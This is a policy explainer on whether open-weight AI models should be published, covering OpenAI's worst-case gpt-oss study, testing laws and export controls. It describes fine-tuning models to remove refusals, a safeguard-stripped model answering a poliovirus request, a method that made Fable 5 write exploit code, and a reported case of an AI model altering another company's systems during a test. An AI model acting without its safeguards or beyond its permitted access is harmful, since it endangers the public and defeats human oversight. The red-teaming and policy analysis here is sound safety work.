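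Greenblatt doesn't campaign for release either, and thinks a company that released such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He expects release to become harmful overall once a model can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy and sustain itself without human help. The same is probably true of models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons. The threshold for AI research may be close. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code and that an OpenAI model cut the company's serving costs by 20%, though neither figure measures research progress directly. Open-weight models have been following closed ones within months.

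### Which premises would have to change

The signatories could accept a restriction on some models if they stopped assuming that wide access benefits defenders in every field. They have a reasonable case in cybersecurity. In biology, they would need to show either that defenders can respond much faster than they did to Covid-19 or that models add little to what attackers can already do. They could keep most of the benefits they describe by publishing models without knowledge of dangerous biology, an approach that antirez and Amodei both consider promising.

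Amodei would have less reason to worry about open weights if new laboratory trials kept finding that AI gives novices little help, or if countries could contain an outbreak before a vaccine was ready. To accept limits on open weights, those who fear concentrated power would have to trust institutions to restrain the closed companies. Amodei argues that courts and regulation can do this, while Sacks considers AI "too powerful to centralize".

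Greenblatt's conclusion depends mainly on how dangerous he expects future AI to be. If someone expected it to kill 0.01% of humanity, or 800,000 people, open release would have to prevent an eighth of those deaths to offset the 100,000 deaths expected from a single year of release. Greenblatt says he would probably oppose release if he expected companies and governments to handle future risks well. His case for open weights would also be weaker if outside safety researchers had better access to closed models, which the companies could provide themselves.

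## Can testing before release decide which weights are published?

Tests can give a developer good reason to keep a model's weights private, but as of December 2026 no law requires developers to do so when a model exceeds a set level of weapons-related ability. In 2025 OpenAI published the best-documented test of this kind, on its own model gpt-oss, and few other developers of open-weight models have done anything similar. Even a strict law would depend on what other countries do, because a single developer outside its jurisdiction could publish a model that anyone can download.

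### Testing the model an attacker would have

A company can test a closed model in the form its customers will use, with classifiers running and refusals in place. If someone later finds a way around these safeguards, the company can fix them and test again. The developer of an open-weight model tests only the first of many versions. Other people will remove its refusals, fine-tune it on subjects that interest them, merge it with other models and connect it to search tools. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that a developer can't fully assess an open-weight model without trying such changes itself.

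Counting how often a model refuses dangerous requests is a common safety test, but it reveals little about this risk. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus. Yoon said he wanted to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct, which is harder to find out. A developer needs to know how good the answers are once the refusals are gone, and how much a determined person could improve them.

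The developer also has to guess how much techniques that don't exist yet will improve the model. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. When such a technique appears, a closed developer can repeat its tests and withdraw the model if necessary, but an open-weight developer's new results come too late to affect the release.

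No standard procedure exists for testing altered models. Developers can choose which alterations to try, how long to train and what to report, so two companies' results are rarely comparable. Casper and colleagues warn that this rewards superficial safeguards, which improve a model's test results at release but are soon removed.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) on 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss. The paper describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

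The researchers first trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models, to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained another version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with much less money might have achieved a good part of it.

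They used four main tests. One had multiple-choice questions about the unwritten know-how involved in making a biological weapon, and another required long answers about the same process. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, covered finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used that were not available online, so the models could not have memorised them.

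The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Long answers on making a weapon | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
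| ProtocolQA | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The released version's score on the long-answer test was a poor guide to what the model could do after additional training. The released version scored about 0% because it always refused to answer. After the additional training, the model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%, though it still scored below the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA.

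OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model can give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. It had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below it. The company also found that an existing open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

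### How much the gpt-oss result proves

OpenAI's reasoning depended heavily on the comparison with o3, which was closer than the summary suggests. The non-profit SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four further biology tests, in which the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. The altered gpt-oss also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

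OpenAI's o3 had beaten the experts' scores on three of the company's four earlier biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, according to METR (2025), which reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study. In July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The gpt-oss model was therefore probably not far below OpenAI's own limit, though outsiders couldn't tell how far.

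METR asked OpenAI to explain what would qualify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, which led to improvements such as additional training on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill on which the decision seemed to depend most. But OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and submitted its review to OpenAI for approval. METR says it kept its conclusions but removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

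METR points out that the threat model also left out the case of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the improved weights. Such a company would have no harmful purpose, but anyone could download the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little training data, used simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Most of their questions were harmless substitutes for the real tasks. They also left the other open-weight models unaltered, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. That error favours caution, because the release probably added less risk than the scores imply.

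OpenAI gave marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what others have already published, more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public. This makes sense for a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest. A company that publishes a model without testing it raises the baseline for its competitors, which makes their next models look safer. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels of risk without a clear jump at any single release, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

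Two models with equal scores can also pose different risks if one is easier to run. Gpt-oss-120b can run on one data-centre processor, while Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights, needs several. More people could therefore use gpt-oss privately, even if Kimi K2 gave equally good answers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of running and fine-tuning might matter, but they based their estimate of marginal risk only on test scores.

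### What other developers have done since

A year after the release, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before publication. An earlier comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), found no tamper-resistant safeguards in Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides software for testing models with and without their safeguards, found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers ran rigorous safety tests. Some developers may test more than they publish, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished tests.

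In the broadest review, RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers still test open-weight models with methods designed for closed ones, and that these methods miss risks specific to open weights. They judge developers' practice against four evaluation approaches, numbered PE1 to PE4. Of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four criteria and most met none. The criteria cover how developers tested their models, so a family that failed them could still be harmless.

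Moonshot AI and Z.ai have since waited up to two weeks between announcing a model and publishing its weights, as with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Neither delay led to a published test of whether the model could help with weapons, and two weeks is too short for a laboratory trial. But staged release lets a developer watch how people use the model while it can still decide not to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues add that a developer could sell fine-tuning on its own servers during this stage, to learn how people would alter the model.

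Meta may be the next large American test case. According to MacCarthy, the company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, after the outside firm running the test mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. In August 2026, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy does not think public weights justify testing the successor less rigorously.

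### What a release threshold would have to specify

OpenAI's definition of High is a starting point for biology, but too vague to settle a close case. It doesn't specify how much help is "meaningful" or how skilled a novice may be. A usable threshold would need to define both, and name the tests and failing scores, before the developer sees the results. Otherwise a company that wants to publish the weights can decide afterwards that a worrying score didn't matter.

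| What the threshold must state | Biology | Guidance software |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable ability | Helping a novice make a known dangerous pathogen | Helping a small group steer a home-built drone into a moving target |
| Existing alternative | The internet and older open-weight models | Free autopilot software and a hired programmer |
| Available tests | Expert questions, troubleshooting and a few laboratory trials | A few simulations and no agreed standard |
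| Possible repair after failure | Remove narrow knowledge and test again | Little that wouldn't also harm civilian engineering |

The threshold also needs a safety margin, because open weights are permanent. One way to write the rule is to publish only if

score after alteration + margin of error + expected later improvement < limit.

Suppose the limit is 54%, the experts' level on ProtocolQA, and an altered model scores 45%. If the margin of error is three points and the developer expects better tools to add eight points over the next few years, the total is 56%, which is over the limit, so the weights should stay private. Apart from the 54%, these numbers are invented. The company could still reasonably offer the model as a closed service, since it could test the model again each year. Estimating the later improvement would be the hardest part, and developers who want to publish have a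 reason to underestimate it.

A question-and-answer score is also useful only if it reflects how much a model helps people in practice. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices got much less help from AI models than the models' scores suggested. A threshold based only on questions might therefore block a model that gives novices little practical help, while one based only on trials with novices might miss a model that helps trained scientists. Trials are also too expensive and slow to repeat for every release, so a regulator would probably need to use quick tests for most models and order a trial when a model comes close to the threshold.

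**Conventional weapons.** OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It has no category for guidance software, which the gpt-oss study didn't test either. Anthropic's simulated drone tests provide scores but no cutoff for release, and choosing one would be difficult. The developer would have to explain why, for example, hitting a vehicle in 15% of launches was acceptable but 20% was not, and how success in a simulation relates to success with a cheap drone in bad weather.

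Comparing the model with the tools people already have would help. Evaluators could give small teams a harmless steering task, let some use the altered model, and limit the others to free software and older models. The task would eventually require supervised tests with real vehicles. Such a trial would be easier to run safely than one with pathogens, since the drones could fly without a payload and land on a marker.

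Acting on a bad test result would be harder. Data filtering may remove narrow knowledge about a virus, but not the general programming skill behind good flight code, so a strict threshold for guidance software could stop developers from publishing capable programming models of any kind. A narrower test, such as whether the model can defeat jamming or follow someone trying to escape, would affect fewer civilian uses, though rescue and delivery drones need some of those skills too.

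### Who requires testing in December 2026

The main rules on testing and disclosure differ mostly in whether they cover open-weight models and whether a government could stop a release.

| Rule | Status | Open-weight models | Can a government stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model duties apply since August 2025 | Covered, with some exemptions for less risky models | It can restrict a model in the EU |
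| California's frontier-model law | In force since January 2026 | Covered | No |
| New York's frontier-model law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Covered | No |
| US voluntary framework | Finalised in August 2026, unpublished | Left out at first, current position unclear | Not formally |
| China's 2023 Interim Measures | In force | Covered when offered as a public service | It can stop a service, mainly over content |

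The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the "systemic risks" their models could pose, as *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains. The Act presumes such risks when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. Testing must include attacks on the model, and developers must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

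The Act exempts some open-source models from other duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so publishing the weights of a very capable model doesn't excuse its developer from testing. The European Commission also interprets "open-source" narrowly. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify in any case, because its licence requires some companies to sign a separate commercial agreement.

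A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that its guidance for developers of open-weight models is to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings before release, because these models are hard to monitor afterwards. The code's list of risks that every signatory must assess includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not conventional ones.

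EU law also bars regulators from imposing a greater burden than their purpose requires. The same paper on proportionality argues that researchers should publish how informative and how expensive their tests are, so that a regulator can choose the cheaper of two equally good tests. This could work against worst-case testing, since OpenAI assumed a budget of millions of dollars. But a cheaper test that leaves the refusals in place wouldn't be as good for an open-weight model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin imposing fines in August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but not from the computers of people who already have it.

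**California and New York.** California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or let the state block a release. It also requires less of smaller companies, although a small company's open weights can spread as widely as a large one's. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws treat help with biological or chemical weapons as a catastrophic risk, but ordinary help with a guided drone would usually fall outside their definitions.

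**US federal government.** Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that this isn't a licence or permit, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August that the government would not test open-weight models. The exemption included Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The administration designed the tests for models with sophisticated hacking abilities, so testing open-weight models might not have revealed anything about weapons.

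Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't easily check whether it includes those open-weight models.

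Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. MacCarthy agrees, because a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls, as Anthropic did in June. That threat puts more pressure on an American company with a service to protect than on a Chinese company that gives its weights away. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

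In September several large technology companies also signed a White House accord, promising internal controls that cover biological and chemical threats and outside auditors to check those controls. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to apply to the wider industry.

Of the bills in Congress, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closest to requiring that models be tested for weapons-related abilities before release. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before releasing them. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally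 have to carry out its recommendations before release.

The bill also lets a developer release a model if the agency misses its deadline. This is a reasonable protection against endless delay for a closed model, because the government can finish its review later and ask for changes, but the release of an open-weight model can't be reversed. The bill requires a new review after substantial modifications, which would be hard to enforce against anonymous people who alter a published model and repost it.

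The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and outside checks. Developers would have to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and let independent organisations review their work, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The version introduced in July would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. By 1 December, one of its authors was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

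An earlier draft of the same package defined a risk as catastrophic if an AI model could foreseeably kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the harm had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or an AI system acting without meaningful oversight. This definition sets no threshold for how likely the harm must be, so a developer could not use it to decide which test scores are too high.

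Senators have discussed stronger powers, including having government auditors test models themselves and letting the government ask federal courts to block unsafe releases, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). None of this is law, and bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. The new Democratic majorities would then have to reintroduce them. Trump suggested in September that he saw no need for new rules.

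China's 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the underlying model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities. Because the measures were written for services, they are poorly suited to model weights that a developer posts for people abroad to download. A Chinese company can comply at home without showing that its published weights would be safe after fine-tuning.

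### Mandatory testing for every capable model

In the July statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they come from. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the test results, rather than a general view about openness, to determine whether a model's weights are too risky to publish.

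Testing before release is fairer than a ban, but it would restrict open-weight developers more than closed ones. A proper test removes an open-weight model's safeguards but can leave a closed model's in place. Open-weight models would therefore fail at a lower level of ability, and Anthropic would face less competition near the frontier. This unequal treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it is also a reason for someone other than the closed companies to set the limits.

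Worst-case testing of open-weight models is useful even though users can remove the safeguards, because it measures what a model can do without them. A model that passes can't give much dangerous help even after someone alters it. This is a better reply to people who call testing pointless than the one MacCarthy gives. MacCarthy argues that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that this is no reason to leave the safeguards out.

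Keeping a model that fails testing from being published is simple if its developer obeys the law, but stopping people from using a foreign model that fails is harder. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that an American ban would stop legitimate companies while people with bad intentions downloaded the weights from abroad. MacCarthy answers that the law can apply to websites such as Hugging Face and to the cloud companies whose servers people use to run large models. Restricting these services would obstruct many people who couldn't run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves, but it would do little to stop a state or anyone using a model small enough for a home computer.

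The larger weakness is that every country's protection depends on the least cautious developer anywhere. Suppose six developers could each publish a dangerous open-weight model, and each has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%.

If five of the six developers agreed never to publish such a model, the chance would fall to 10%, all of it from the sixth. If all six agreed and each had a 1% chance of breaking the agreement, the total chance would be about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a law covering only American developers could do much less than its strictness suggests, particularly when Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

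Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because AI-enabled biological weapons threaten China too. MacCarthy wants the United States to offer access to its market in exchange for cooperation, by requiring every model sold or used there to pass the same tests. He considers exempting open-weight models a mistake, partly because the United States would lose this leverage. Companies that depend on American customers might agree to the tests. Moonshot AI might have less reason to agree for weights it already gives away, though it also sells access through its own service and licenses K3 to large hosts.

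An incentive could persuade some American companies to accept testing before release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each only after it passes an independent risk evaluation. This would give people safer alternatives to Chinese models, but a weapon maker could still choose the most dangerous model available.

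Cooperation on testing has been fragile even between allies. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, then dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Agreement with China would be harder, since each side would have to trust the other's tests or let foreign inspectors examine valuable models.

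National testing can provide a warning even when it can't prevent publication. In 2024 the US government's NTIA observed that closed models' abilities are a good indication of what open-weight models will be able to do later. If a government tests a new closed model without its safeguards and finds that it gives novices substantial help with a pathogen, officials have reason to expect an open-weight model with similar abilities, perhaps within months. They can prepare in the meantime, even if that model's developer never submits it for testing.

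## Can export controls stop model weights from spreading?

Export controls can restrict who receives a closed model, but they can do almost nothing to stop the spread of weights that are already published. American rules generally exempt published technology, and China proposed a similar exemption in October 2026. Hosted models are much easier to restrict. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two of them worldwide within hours.

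### What counts as an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. The regulations also cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing the design of a navigation sensor abroad can therefore require a licence even if no sensor is shipped.

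BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner. Releasing technology or source code (a program as programmers write it) to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the rules treat it as an export to that person's home country. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version a computer runs.

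Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), technology is released when inspecting an item reveals it to a foreign person, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. If BIS controlled a model's weights, an engineer from India opening the file in San Francisco would probably count as a deemed export to India.

Most export controls stop applying once the technology is public. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, for instance from a library, an open conference or a public website. A company may therefore need a licence to send closed weights to one laboratory abroad, but generally doesn't need one to post its weights publicly. This is backwards for preventing weapons, because posting the weights makes them available to far more people. But the exclusion lets scientists publish without asking the government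 first, and requiring a licence for something everybody already has would achieve little.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it received an export control order in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

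The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Neither side mentioned biological or conventional weapons, but the government could use the same power on a model that helps with those.

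The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer.

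The government relaxed the order in two steps. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News, 2026). By then Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The company restored Fable 5 to users around the world on 1 July. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to make sure the model was aligned with American interests (Bove, 2026).

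### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic's customers used Fable 5 over the internet and received its answers but not its weights. BIS had for years treated such services as outside its control. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter arrived.

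Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Congress also seems to have doubted that BIS could control remote access to American technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS that power and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had it.

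Commerce could argue that giving access to a hosted model is equivalent to releasing it, since a rival can use distillation to train its own model on the hosted model's answers. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

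Rozenshtein sets out a better argument for the government, which is that a model's answer might count as technology if it contains information necessary for developing a controlled item, whatever the status of the model. This argument fits weapons design well, because if Claude wrote code for a controlled guidance system and sent it to a user in Yemen, the code would cross a border just as an emailed blueprint does. But Lutnick's letter covered the two models as a whole and didn't identify any dangerous answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the debate about chips and weights has obscured the question of whether answers are controlled.

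Controlling answers would also be hard in practice, for the same reasons that companies struggle to screen requests about guidance software. Such a control would not cover answers from open-weight models, because when someone abroad runs a downloaded model, their own machine produces the answer and nobody has exported it.

No court settled the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). War on the Rocks also describes the law as unsettled, and criticizes the government for having no standard process for checking the claim against Anthropic before it acted.

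### Why the order works on only one kind of model

The government's legal authority over Fable 5 was doubtful, but it had complete practical control because one company could switch the model off. No company can switch off published weights, so even clear legal authority over them would achieve very little.

| What happens | Is it an export under US rules? | What an order can achieve |
|---|---|---|
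| A person abroad uses a hosted American model | Disputed | The company can end access within hours |
| A company sends closed weights to a firm abroad | Yes, and it may need a licence | It can prevent the transfer but not undo it |
| An American company publishes its weights | Generally outside the rules once public | It can remove the company's own copy |
| A Chinese company publishes its weights | Generally outside the rules once public | Almost nothing |

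The order therefore applied to a model with unusually strict safeguards, and some of its users had reason to look for one with fewer. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. The Next Web reports that Z.ai's shares rose 33%. A Japanese developer advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers abroad to use open weights. Most of these customers are harmless, but a weapon maker who also switched models would escape Anthropic's monitoring.

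Some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models as retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they could deny Moonshot AI American hardware or software but would not stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions instead, but the main statute behind sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech had argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. The argument might be even stronger for published weights, since people can read, copy and study the file.

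### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States had already tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned advanced chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Faegre Drinker. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule exempted freely available weights.

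The rule also covered closed weights that a foreign developer produced in a data centre equipped with certain controlled chips, and any fine-tuned versions of those weights (BIS, 2025). Companies based in a list of favoured countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely. Operators of approved data centres had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a carefully reviewed service.

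The same guidelines allowed data centres to offer hosted models to customers, and stated that they did not prevent anyone from deliberately publishing weights. The rule was therefore meant to stop private transfers and theft. But the exemption also gave developers a reason to publish, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries outside the favoured group could avoid the American restrictions by making their models open. Once a developer had published its weights, no government could guard them any longer. Most companies that sell access to their models would probably not publish the weights to avoid a licence.

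In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, the Commerce Department had not completed the rescission, though many accounts describe the rule as rescinded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the original rule legally remained in effect and that they had to weigh the risk of later penalties themselves.

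Enforcing the rule would not have settled the June dispute, because it controlled weights and left hosted access alone.

### China's draft list

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's letter demanded the opposite for this kind of hosted access.

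The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

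The exemption can't recall Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, but simplified licensing could matter for their successors. If a developer needs a licence before it first publishes a model on the list, Chinese officials could refuse, or ask for tests, while the weights are still private. The American publication exclusion gives officials no such opportunity. China might not use licensing to keep weapons knowledge from spreading, since officials could grant the licences routinely or refuse them for commercial reasons.

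### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has twice tried to use export law to stop people from posting files online. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators looked into him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because books were controlled much less strictly than disks. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

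Other programmers challenged the rules in court. Philip Karn asked to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the book's code, and the State Department allowed the book but not the disk. A federal judge sided with the government in 1996. Daniel Bernstein sued over an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and too little supervision by the courts. It left open whether object code is speech.

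The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. A few months later, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit also held that the US constitution protects encryption source code as speech. But it added that a court should take into account what the code can do, and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

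Under the relaxed system, the licence exception reproduced by Casemine generally allowed people to post encryption source code if they notified the government. The publication exclusion still has special rules for encryption. The government had given up on stopping the spread of encryption, partly because American companies were losing business to foreign ones. A team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. American rules on open weights would face the same difficulty now, with Chinese developers as the foreign suppliers.

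### Files for printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the group to take them down, but copies remained on other websites. The group sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its freedom of speech.

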